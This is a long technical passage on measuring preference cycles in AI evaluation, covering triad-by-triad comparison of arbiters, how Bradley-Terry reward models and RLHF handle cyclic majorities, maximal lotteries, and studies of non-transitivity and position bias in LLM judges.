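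They match for different reasons. Arbiter 3 removes one cycle and adds another, on B, C and D, so its total stays the same. Arbiter 4 reverses the real cycle, so A, B and C each lose one win and gain another. The total depends only on how many wins each alternative has, so it can't change. *Rock, Paper, Scissors, Etc* (2018) gives a more general result, Ryser's theorem that if every alternative has the same number of wins in two tournaments, you can turn one into the other by reversing cyclic triads one at a time. No measure based only on win totals can detect any of those reversals.

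Matching the total by accident is also easy. There are 1,024 tournaments on five named alternatives, and 120 of them have exactly one cyclic triad. The triad is A, B and C in only 12 of those 120, and the cycle runs in the right direction in only six of the 12.

### Comparing the triads one at a time

The remedy is to compare each triad in the population with the same triad in the arbiter's output before totaling. Each triad then falls into one of five groups: cycle removed, cycle added, cycle reversed, cycle kept in the same direction, or transitive in both.

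| Arbiter | Kept | Reversed | Removed | Added | Still transitive | ...but in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Arbiter 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Arbiter 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Arbiter 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 |

No two arbiters have the same row in the table, which also shows what the coefficient leaves out. The population's total is the number of cycles kept, reversed and removed, and the arbiter's total is the number kept, reversed and added. The arbiter's total minus the population's is therefore the number added minus the number removed. An arbiter that removed 50 cycles and added 50 would have a difference of zero, the same as one that made no mistakes.

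Cycle preservation is the number of the population's cyclic triads that the arbiter keeps in the same direction. The population has one cyclic triad, which Arbiter 2 preserves and the other three arbiters do not. If a triad only had to stay cyclic, Arbiter 4 would count as preserving the cycle even though it reverses the majority preference on all three pairs.

The last column matters because an arbiter can handle cycles perfectly and still be useless. Suppose an arbiter keeps A over B, B over C and C over A, but puts D and E above all three. It preserves the cycle, adds none, and has the same coefficient as the population, 0.8. But it also makes D the Condorcet winner, reverses six majorities, five of them unanimous, and puts all nine transitive triads in the wrong order. The five groups show what happened to the cycles, so an evaluator still needs the edge-flip distance or the margin-weighted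 disagreement to measure how good the arbiter is otherwise.

The comparison takes little computing, since thirty alternatives have only 4,060 triads. But it requires the population's majority preferences, which the coefficient doesn't. The St. Louis records, for instance, contain one vulnerability score per household. Scores can't form a cycle, so a comparison against them would count every cyclic triad in a model's answers as added or as a product of ties, and could never show that the model had removed one.

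Skipping pairs is also a bigger problem here than it is for the coefficient. A random 40% of pairs is enough to estimate how common cycles are in a large dataset. But if the population has a single cycle, there is only a 6.4% chance that a sample of that size includes all three of its pairs, so an evaluator usually can't tell whether the arbiter kept it.

### What triads miss about longer cycles

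Checking triads is enough to tell whether any cycles exist, but only if every pair has an answer. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan point out that when some answers are missing, a longer cycle can exist without any cyclic triad. For example, if an evaluator asks only about A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and A, the answers can form a cycle of four even though no triad is complete.

Even when every pair has been answered, triads are a slightly odd unit to count. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, remarked that Kendall and Babington Smith gave only simplicity and convenience as reasons for counting triads instead of larger groups. Counting only triads gives very little information about how many alternatives a cycle involves.

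*On Subtournaments of a Tournament* (Moon, 1966) shows that if a top cycle contains all *n* alternatives, each belongs to at least one cyclic triad, but the whole tournament can have as few as *n* − 2. With thirty alternatives, that minimum is 28 cyclic triads out of a possible 1,120, which gives a coefficient of 0.975. This is close to the value for a perfect ranking, even though majority rule could not eliminate any of the alternatives.

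The same 28 cyclic triads could all lie among the bottom nine alternatives, with the other 21 in a clear order above them. The coefficient would still be 0.975, but there would be a Condorcet winner, and the cycles would hardly matter for choosing the best option.

This weakness also affects statistical tests. In simulations, *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) found that a test based on the number of cyclic triads had limited power to detect that comparisons didn't fit the assumed model, and attributed this to the test's reliance on local triads. Comparing triads one at a time helps because it shows which alternatives the errors involve, but it doesn't replace computing the top cycle in both tournaments and checking whether they are the same.

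### Stable cycles and random ones

An added cycle in one set of answers may not appear in the next. Arbiter 2 might put D above C every time, or it might do so only three times in ten and this run happened to be one of the three. The triad table from a single run would look the same in both cases.

Stable totals don't show that the same triads were cyclic each time. In Pokharel and colleagues' study, the coefficients from the two runs never differed by more than 0.01, which shows only that the models produced cycles at a steady rate. Agreement between final rankings isn't much better evidence. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) re-ran an LLM judge ten times on two benchmarks that compare models with a baseline. Individual verdicts changed from run to run, but no model's overall win or loss changed, because each result pooled hundreds of verdicts.

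To separate the two kinds of cycle, an evaluator has to ask about the same pairs repeatedly and follow individual triads. Psychologists have long done this with people. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* describes an experiment on people with damage to part of the frontal lobe. Participants chose from each of the ten possible pairs of five items 15 times, separately for art, brands and gambles. The choices of people with the damage varied, but all of them were consistent with transitive preferences plus some randomness.

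For each pair, the evaluator can take the answer that the arbiter gave in most runs and apply the triad table to the resulting tournament. A cycle that survives is stable, at least provisionally. Researchers call the absence of such cycles weak stochastic transitivity. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) used it as one of two criteria to reclassify the participants, whom Kalenscher and colleagues had sorted in the original study with a purely descriptive index of intransitivity.

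If Arbiter 2 puts D above C in 30% of runs and orders every other pair the same way each time, a single run has a 30% chance of showing the added cycle, and a majority over 15 runs has about a 5% chance. If it puts D above C in 90% of runs, the majority will almost certainly show the cycle.

There is also a rough check that needs only two runs. Suppose the arbiter reverses each majority at random with the same probability *e*, independently of the others. A transitive triad then becomes cyclic with probability *e*(1 − *e*), and two answers to the same question differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If errors are purely random, the share of transitive triads that turn cyclic should therefore be about half the share of answers that change between runs. A much larger share suggests that some of the added cycles are systematic. An arbiter that always put D above C would be the extreme case, since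 its answers would never change and yet one of the population's nine transitive triads would be cyclic every time. (Real error rates vary between pairs, so this is a warning sign and not a test.)

Longer lists of alternatives need more repeated runs. At an error rate of 10%, a given transitive triad has less than a one in a thousand chance of appearing cyclic in all three of three runs. But thirty alternatives have 4,060 triads, so about three of them would appear cyclic in all three by chance.

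Repeating a question word for word only addresses randomness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists randomness as one of several sources of unreliability in LLM judges, alongside systematic biases such as a preference for whichever option comes first. An arbiter that always chose the first option would produce the same cycle every time it was asked "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", and the opposite cycle if the evaluator swapped the order within each question. Repeated runs should therefore include both orders and more than one wording.

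Some cycles survive even that. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested seven models on every pair of 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings, and repeated each version. It reports that GPT-OSS 20B's choices about whom a runaway car should kill formed a cycle. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Across the models and tasks, violations of transitivity were larger than random error around a single ranking could explain, even when the wording and order were fixed.

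Taking the majority over runs can create a cycle that no single run contains, as with Condorcet's voters. This can happen when an arbiter answers from a different ranking in each run. An evaluator should therefore record both how often each triad is cyclic within single runs and whether it is cyclic in the majority. A cycle that appears only in the majority comes from an arbiter that keeps changing its ranking, and somebody who consults it once will not see the cycle.

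## Reward models trained on people whose majorities cycle

A reward model always ranks responses, even when the majority preferences it learns from are cyclic. Which ranking it learns matters because developers use its scores to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns scores from their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly.

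### How comparisons become scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a prediction. If *r*(x) is the score of response x, then:

predicted share who prefer x to y = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*(x) − *r*(y))))

The model predicts an even split when two options have equal scores. It predicts that the higher-scoring option wins 73% of comparisons when it leads by 1, and 88% when it leads by 2. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable. Training software does this by minimizing a loss, which for each comparison is log(1 + *e*^(−(winner's score − loser's score))). The loss is close to zero when the winner's score is much higher than the loser's, and large when it is much lower.

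At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If the prediction were too low, raising the response's score would improve the fit, and if it were too high, lowering the score would. When people compare every pair equally often, a higher-scoring response has more predicted wins than a lower-scoring one, because its predicted chance is better against every opponent. It therefore also has more actual wins, so ranking responses by score is the same as ranking them by total wins, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently.

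If each of the 21 people compares every pair once, A wins 66 comparisons: 15 against B, 9 against C, and 21 each against D and E. B wins 63, C 51, D 30 and E none. The fitted order is A B C D E, the same as Arbiter 1's output. It is also the ranking with the lowest Kemeny cost, though the two methods often produce different rankings. Like Arbiter 1, the reward model makes A a Condorcet winner when the population has none.

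E is a special case. It never wins, so the fit keeps improving as its score falls, and no finite score is best. Adding a small penalty on the squares of the scores fixes this without changing the order. Without E, the fitted scores are about 2.18 for A, 2.01 for B, 1.33 for C and 0 for D, and they predict the following:

| Preference | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 71% | 54% |
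| B over C | 71% | 66% |
| A over C | 43% | 70% |
| C over D | 57% | 79% |
| A over D | 100% | 90% |
| B over D | 100% | 88% |

The largest error is on A and C, the pair that closes the cycle. The scores give no sign that this prediction is less reliable than the others.

Training the language model can turn A's narrow lead over B into near-total dominance. In the standard setup, a penalty limits how far the model drifts from its original behavior. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result, in which each response's original probability is multiplied by *e*^(β × score), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Training then multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 1.2 when β is 1 and by almost 200 when β is 30.

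The invented winner also depends on which other responses are on the list. Suppose the list includes a near-copy of C that everybody ranks right next to C. B gains 15 wins against the copy and A gains only 9, so B now leads 78 to 75. Nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C, but the reward model now puts B first, against the preference of the 15 people who prefer A to B. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies are common because language models generate many paraphrases of the same answer. They describe a weighted fit that gives less weight to responses that have many similar ones on the list, though somebody has to decide how to measure similarity.

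### What scores can and cannot represent

A different fitting method would not have preserved the cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can score the majority's choice above the other response in every pair if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. Matching the majority's choice in every pair is a weaker requirement than Bradley-Terry's, under which the scores must also predict the share of people who prefer each response.

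The proof is short. Scores can't reproduce a cycle, and without one the majorities form a ranking, so any scores that decrease down the ranking will do. The theorem applies to every model that gives each response one score, however large the model or its training set. (It doesn't apply to models that add a cyclic part to the scores.)

Their second result is that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. It rests on several assumptions:

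- Each person has a strict ranking of all the responses.
- People draw their rankings independently from the same probability distribution.
- That distribution is either uniform over all rankings, an assumption known as impartial culture, or a Luce model. A Luce model gives each response a positive weight and fills the ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits.
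- There are at least three people, and their number stays fixed while the number of responses grows.

Under these assumptions, the probability that no cycle exists shrinks at least exponentially with the number of responses. For example, if three people rank the responses uniformly at random, any three given responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. A hundred responses contain 33 non-overlapping groups of three, and the rankings within each group are independent of those within the others. The chance that none of these groups forms a cycle is therefore (17/18)^33, or about 15%. This means the chance of a cycle somewhere among the hundred responses is at least about 85%. With 300 responses, it is at least about 99.7%.

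But a single cycle in a long list of responses is a weak finding. It may involve three mediocre responses, and a reward model that removes it could still agree with the majority on nearly every pair. Cycles are much less common in short lists. Liu and colleagues drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses and found cyclic majorities in about 6% of the mixtures.

The Luce result also applies more to small panels of labelers than to large populations. If response x has weight 2 and y has weight 1, each person ranks x above y with probability two thirds. In a very large population, the majorities would therefore follow the weights and form a ranking. When the weights differ, the theorem's cycles come from having few people judge many responses, and they would disappear if enough people judged the same responses. The cycle among the 21 people instead comes from three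 blocs with different orders of preference, so a population of 21 million in the same proportions would have the same cycle.

Liu and colleagues also show that Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses, *n*, grows. With three people, the chance that one exists falls roughly as 1/√*n*, and with a large odd number of people it falls at a rate close to 1/*n*. The chance still tends to zero if a minority of the people have arbitrary rankings. But these rates are of little use for judging a particular list of responses. For three people with uniformly random rankings, the paper's explicit upper bound falls below 1 only at about 10^30 responses, although its simulations follow the predicted rate.

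### Experiments with three colors

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the preferences of small simulated populations. The prompt asked for a favorite color, and the possible answers were red (R), green (G) and blue (B). Each dataset contained 2,048 comparisons. For each comparison, the researchers drew two colors at random, drew a person from the population, and recorded which color that person preferred.

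The experiment used three copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One copy became a Bradley-Terry reward model, and a second learned to maximize its scores, as in ordinary RLHF. The third learned by Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which samples several answers from the model and rewards each one by the average share of people who prefer it to the others, so an answer's reward depends on the other answers the model currently generates.

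| Simulated population | Majorities | RLHF answers | SPO answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people rank R G B; 3 rank B R G | B over R, B over G, R over G | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same people, without green | B over R | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| 3 people whose majorities cycle | A cycle of all three | Green, always | Each about a third of the time |

The first population has no cycle. Three of the five people put blue first, so blue is the Condorcet winner, but RLHF chose red because red has the highest Borda total, with 7 wins to blue's 6 and green's 2. Blue beats red by 3 to 2, but all five people prefer red to green and only three prefer blue to green. Red therefore gets two more wins than blue against green, which nobody ranks first, and only one fewer when the two are compared directly. Without green, the reward model learns only from comparisons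 between red and blue, and RLHF chooses blue.

A reward model can therefore misrepresent a majority ranking that scores could have represented perfectly. Liu and colleagues use the same five rankings to make this point. They prove that suitable scores exist when the majorities have no cycles, but a Bradley-Terry fit may not find them.

In the cyclic population, each color has the same expected number of wins, so the true scores are equal. Chance differences in the sampled comparisons and in training determine which color scores slightly higher. The language model then gives that color every time, so a user could not tell whether it came out ahead by chance or had unanimous support.

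The experiments are too small to show how often any of this happens in commercial systems. The researchers also removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, which would normally have kept some variety in the answers. The two methods also ran under different conditions. The SPO run lasted 30 epochs instead of 4, had an extra incentive for varied answers, and had 10% of each batch filled with colors drawn evenly. These settings weaken the third result, because the correct mixture for that population is an even split, which an incentive for variety also favors. A cycle with unequal margins would have been a better test. The settings don't explain the first result, because SPO still settled on blue.

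### Showing a cycle as a mixture

The even split in the third experiment is a maximal lottery, a concept Kreweras introduced and Fishburn developed. A lottery assigns a probability to each response instead of choosing one. We compare two lotteries by drawing a response from each and taking the majority's margin between them, which is negative if the majority prefers the second lottery's response. A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is zero or more.

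When three alternatives form a cycle at the top, the maximal lottery gives each one a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the population of 21, the margins are 9 between B and C, 3 between A and C, and 9 between A and B, so A gets 3/7, B gets 1/7 and C gets 3/7. Against A, the lottery loses by 9 with probability 1/7 and wins by 3 with probability 3/7, which averages to zero. It also breaks even against B and C, and it beats D and E.

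Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. Two models each produce a response, and both are trained to produce the one that people are more likely to prefer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can gain by changing its behavior. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the ideal solution is a maximal lottery, and SPO belongs to the same family of methods. In a maximal lottery, adding an exact copy of one option doesn't change the probabilities of the others. If the list contained two identical versions of C, they would share C's 3/7 between them.

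Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, the equilibrium is a single response if there is a Condorcet winner and a mixture of responses if there isn't. A mixture therefore indicates a cycle among the top responses. This holds only when there is no penalty for drifting from the reference model. With a penalty, ordinary RLHF also produces varied answers, so variety is not evidence of a cycle.

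Even an exact maximal lottery omits much of the information in a tournament, including any cycles below a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, where one beats the other three and those three form a cycle. The equilibrium puts all its probability on the winner.

The mixture can also omit part of the top cycle. In another of the paper's examples, all four responses belong to the top cycle, but only three appear in the mixture, each with probability 1/3. That example has the same arrows as A, B, C and D in Arbiter 2's output, with D as the omitted response. Summarizing Arbiter 2's judgments as a maximal lottery with equal margins would therefore hide the false cycle through D.

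A maximal lottery also does not show which way a cycle runs. Reversing all three majorities among A, B and C while keeping the sizes of their margins leaves the probabilities at 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7, so the lottery would not reveal Arbiter 4's error. In the color experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe the cyclic population twice, once with red beating blue and once with blue beating red, and an even split is correct for both.

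An evaluator should not read the probabilities as scores, because C has a higher probability than B even though 15 of the 21 people prefer B to C. To measure the model's preference between B and C, an evaluator has to test it on that pair.

### Condorcet-winner recovery and top-cycle overlap

Many users care most about which option comes first, so a score for that is a useful addition to the triad counts. Condorcet-winner recovery compares the population's Condorcet winner, if it has one, with the arbiter's:

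| Population | Arbiter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Has a Condorcet winner | Has the same one | Recovered |
| Has a Condorcet winner | Has none, or a different one | Lost |
| Has none | Has one | Invented |
| Has none | Has none | Correctly absent |

In the color experiments, RLHF missed the majority winner, blue, in the first population and found it in the second. In the third population, which had no majority winner, RLHF still chose green. SPO found blue in both of the first two populations and produced a mixture in the third, which counts as correct because there was no winner to find.

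An evaluator should calculate two rates over many questions: how often the arbiter recovers a winner that exists, and how often it invents one when none exists. A single accuracy figure would favor reward models whenever most populations have a Condorcet winner. A reward model always has a top response unless there is an exact tie, so it can never be correct about populations without a winner. If 95 of 100 questions have a Condorcet winner, a model that recovers all 95 would be 95% accurate even though it invents a winner for all five of the others.

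When there is no Condorcet winner, the top cycle gives a more detailed comparison. Top-cycle overlap is the number of alternatives in both top cycles divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 when the two sets are the same and 0 when they share no alternatives.

| Arbiter | Condorcet winner | Outcome | Top cycle | Overlap with A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter 1 | A | Invented | A | 1/3 |
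| Arbiter 2 | None | Correctly absent | A, B, C, D | 3/4 |
| Arbiter 3 | A | Invented | A | 1/3 |
| Arbiter 4 | None | Correctly absent | A, B, C | 1 |

Arbiter 2 gets full credit for having no Condorcet winner, but the overlap shows that it added D to the top cycle. The evaluator should also list the missing and extra members, because an overlap of 3/4 would also result if the arbiter had dropped one of four real contenders. Dropping a real contender tends to go with removing cycles, while adding a hopeless one tends to go with adding them.

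Neither measure replaces the comparison of triads. Arbiter 4 scores perfectly on both, although it reverses every majority in the cycle. Arbiters 1 and 3 have identical rows, although only Arbiter 3 adds a false cycle, which these measures can't detect because it is below A.

A reward model's top cycle is a single response, so its overlap with a population's top cycle of three responses can't exceed 1/3. Its ranking determines only whether the response it puts first belongs to the population's top cycle. In the population of 21, the reward model puts A first, and A belongs to the top cycle.

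### Does RLHF respect majority rankings?

Researchers disagree about how well RLHF does when the majorities contain no cycle. They judge it by pairwise majority consistency, which requires a method to return a ranking if that ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. A Bradley-Terry fit fails this test on the five people's preferences, because their majorities form the ranking B, R, G and the fit returns R, B, G.

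*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves a negative result about a more realistic kind of reward model. Training can't set each of a real model's scores freely, because the model also has to score responses that it never saw in training. In the paper, each response has a list of numerical features, and its score is a weighted sum of them. The paper assumes that each person's own ranking also comes from a weighted sum of these features, and it applies the standard only when some choice of weights would reproduce the majority ranking.

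Even then, any method in a broad class fails for some populations. The class covers the usual convex loss functions, including Bradley-Terry's, and the methods fail even with the same number of comparisons for every pair. They can also rank x below y when everybody prefers x. A Bradley-Terry fit with a separate score for each response never does that, since a response that everybody prefers to another has more total wins. Halpern and colleagues explain that the weights affect all the scores at once, so these methods may rank one pair wrongly, even a unanimous one, to do better on pairs that count for more in the total loss.

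In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reply that RLHF does meet the standard under realistic labeling. They assume that exactly one person judges each pair of responses, because a second opinion would double the cost. Each share is then either 0 or 1, and a response's total wins are the number of opponents it beats. If the labels form a ranking of *n* responses, the top one has *n* − 1 wins, the next has *n* − 2, and so on, so the fitted order matches the ranking. If there is a Condorcet winner, it has the most wins and comes first.

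The argument is correct, but the "majority" it refers to is a single label. Suppose a different random person judges each pair in the five-person color example. Blue wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. RLHF would reliably put the labels' winner first, but that winner would be red more often than blue. With the 21 people, about 60% of such sets of labels would have a Condorcet winner, although the population has none.

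So the two results don't contradict each other. They count labels differently, and Xiao and colleagues allow each response its own free score, while Ge and colleagues require the scores to come from shared features. Xiao and colleagues' result does little to show that an arbiter represents a population, because it guarantees agreement with the labels and not with the people. They call RLHF's success on this standard largely incidental and a result of limited labeling budgets.

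They propose a better method for cases where several people judge each pair. The developer replaces the judgments on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice, then fits the scores to those labels. This ranks responses by the number of majorities they win, known as the Copeland rule. With free scores, it always returns the majority ranking when there is one. In the color example, blue has two wins, red one and green none, so the method returns the majority ranking, B R G. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems already replace individual judgments with majority labels.

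The Copeland rule also represents cycles more accurately. A, B and C each win three majorities among the 21 people, so their fitted scores would be exactly equal. In general, a majority tournament has a tie in its win counts if and only if it contains a cycle, so ties in an exact fit would show that a cycle exists. The ties would not show the cycle's direction, and in practice small training errors would break them, as they did in the color experiment.

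Flattening the labels doesn't fully solve the problem when scores must come from features. Ge and colleagues show that their version of flattening meets the majority standard, but that no method of this kind can respect every unanimous preference if it uses only which side has the majority. They designed a more complex rule, also based on Copeland's, that satisfies both requirements when each person's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the features.

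Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop that assumption in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. Their method adds a correction to each response's weighted sum and minimizes the total correction needed to satisfy the majority and unanimity requirements. Corrections aren't available for responses outside the training data, so a second version also penalizes the pairs that the weighted sum alone ranks incorrectly. They also report that the proof by Ge and colleagues contains an incorrect value, which can be fixed without affecting the result.

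They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements about a question under discussion. In samples of 500 questions, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with weighted features reversed 17.51% of the group preferences that the test counted. The new method reversed 1.39%, using only the weighted sum. The paper's summary calls this a 16.12% reduction, but it is a reduction of 16.12 percentage points, or 92% in relative terms. The test used the same preferences that the models were fitted to, so it shows that much better weights exist for these data, but not how well they would work on new questions.

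The test also ignores some majorities when a group's majority preferences contain a cycle. The method first deletes enough of them to break the cycle, keeping any unanimous ones, and then counts errors only among the rest. For the 21 people, it could delete the majority for C over A. The ranking A B C D E would then have no errors and would satisfy every requirement in the paper, although it removes the population's only cycle. Pairwise majority consistency also misses this, because it imposes no requirement when the majorities are cyclic.

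## LLM judges that produce cycles of their own

An LLM judge is a language model that compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Because it judges each pair separately, it can produce cycles, which a reward model can't. Researchers have measured how often this happens in several models, but the rates they report depend heavily on what they count as a failure of transitivity.

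### Two measures of non-transitivity

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo as judges. They used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions that ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their answers to a baseline model's. They took answers from 20 models and used AlpacaEval's own prompt to have the judges choose between two answers to the same instruction.

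They recorded the probability the judge gave to each answer's label, not only its choice. They called the judge four times for each pair of answers, twice in each order, and averaged the probabilities into a win rate between 0 and 1. They treated a win rate from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie.

Their first measure is the percentage of non-transitive cases (PNT). For any three models:

PNT = 100 × (instructions with non-transitive judgments) / (all instructions)

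Each of the three pairs can end in a win, a loss or a tie, which makes 27 patterns. Thirteen of them fit a ranking that allows ties. Of the other 14, only two are cycles, and the remaining 12 contain at least one tie, as when the judge prefers A to B and B to C but rates A and C as equal.

Because of its tie rule, PNT can count a triad as non-transitive even when the majorities are transitive. If two of the 21 people swapped A and C, A would beat C by 11 to 10 and the majorities would be transitive. But 11/21 is about 0.524, which PNT counts as a tie, so the triad would still count as non-transitive.

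PNT also ignores the size of a violation. If A always beats B and B always beats C, it treats a win rate of 0.49 for A over C the same as a win rate of 0. Xu and colleagues therefore added a second measure, soft non-transitivity deviation (SNTD), which uses the Bradley-Terry model to predict each win rate from the other two. Write *p*(x, y) for the rate at which x beats y. Then:

- *s*(x, y) = ln(*p*(x, y) / (1 − *p*(x, y)))
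- predicted *p*(A, B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*s*(A, C) − *s*(B, C))))
- SNTD = the average, over the three pairs, of the divergence between the observed and predicted rates

(The paper prints the exponent with the opposite sign, but its worked example matches the version above.) The divergence is Jensen-Shannon, which is zero when the two rates are equal and largest when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Of the 21 people, 71% prefer A to B, but the rates for the other two pairs predict 23%. The figures are the same for B over C. For A over C, the actual rate is 43% and the predicted rate is 86%. The SNTD of this triad, using natural logarithms, is about 0.12. Subtracting every rate from 100% would reverse the cycle but leave the score unchanged, so SNTD could not detect Arbiter 4's error.

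SNTD can also be positive when there is no cycle. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4-Turbo's answers tied with GPT-4o's at 0.50, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's at 0.68. The predicted rate for GPT-4-Turbo over Claude 3 Opus is then 0.68, but the judge's actual rate was 0.72, so SNTD is positive.

### How often the two judges were non-transitive

The researchers chose four groups of three models, some close in quality and some far apart. The percentages after the models' names are win rates on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. "Ties count" is the paper's main result, and "cycles only" is its result without the tie rule. Without that rule, exact ties are so rare that nearly every remaining case is a cycle.

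| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo: ties count | GPT-4-Turbo: cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo: ties count | GPT-3.5-Turbo: cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi-34B (29.7%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
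| Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%), GPT-4 (22.1%) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when judging the three models closest in quality. Its SNTD was also highest for that group, at 0.143, and lowest for the most widely spaced group, at 0.112. When Xu and colleagues examined every group of three among the 20 models, both measures were again highest for the models closest in quality.

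Most of the cases in the main result involve ties rather than cycles. For the closest group, at most 23 of the 68 instructions counted by PNT can be cycles, so at least 45 involve a tie. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on the second group, at most two of 181 cases can be cycles. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25% of triads, but neither judge reached 3%. The conclusion that GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, is much less transitive therefore depends on counting ties. On cycles alone, it did better than GPT-4-Turbo on two of the four groups.

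Xu and colleagues suspect that fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, made GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices transitive, so transitivity alone does not make it a good judge.

When the researchers averaged the win rates from GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all the instructions, no three of the 20 models formed a cycle. Averages over many questions can therefore hide cycles that occur on individual questions. However, in a rerun that used one call per comparison, with the answers in random order, the averages did contain a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

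AlpacaEval's averages still gave rankings that depended on the baseline model. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. They recommend comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. But a leaderboard is a ranking and can't contain cycles, so agreement with it doesn't measure whether a judge reproduces a cycle in people's votes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may be non-transitive too, which would limit how closely any such method can match them.

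### Position bias and swapping the answers

Both judges were sensitive to which answer came first. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, changing the order reversed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was more consistent, but for the three closest models it gave the same three preferences in both orders on only 217 of the 805 instructions.

Those 217 instructions included one of the 68 non-transitive cases. The rate of non-transitivity was about 0.5% where order made no difference and 11% where it did. This does not prove that order caused the violations, because the judge is also more likely to change its verdict when two answers are equally good. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, but their evidence from this group is a single instruction.

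The usual remedy is to ask the judge about each pair in both orders and average the results. Compared with showing each pair in a random order, this reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%. The improvement was smallest for the three closest models.

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased the number of violations, probably because of the tie rule. A judge that strongly prefers whichever answer comes first gives opposite results in the two orders. Averaging them removes the position bias but gives a score of about 0.5, which carries little information about which answer is better. PNT then records a tie, and ties can make a triad non-transitive.

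SNTD, by contrast, measures the deviation in individual judgments before averaging, so opposite position biases do not cancel out. This may be why GPT-3.5-Turbo had an SNTD of about 0.26 on every group even though it produced few cycles.

The researchers also tried other prompts on the three closest models. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases only from 68 to 64. Asking it to explain its reasoning first increased the number of instructions with fully consistent preferences from 217 to 301, but increased the non-transitive cases to 153. Without the tie rule, these cases rose from 23 to 47. So a change that makes a judge less sensitive to order can make it less transitive.

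### Rates for GPT-4o, Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human preferences between answers to questions that need a detailed explanation. They tested three models as judges, asking each about every pair three times and taking its majority verdict.

| Judge | Transitivity violations | Agreement with human preferences | Change in agreement after swapping the answers |
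|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 69.4% | +0.5 points |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | 68.4% | −1.7 points |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% | 68.3% | −2.0 points |

The violation rates differ by a factor of three, but the three judges agreed with people almost equally often, so the number of cycles is a poor guide to which judge represents people best. GPT-4o's verdicts also changed least when the answers swapped places. This fits the idea that position bias contributes to cycles, but three models are too few to establish it.

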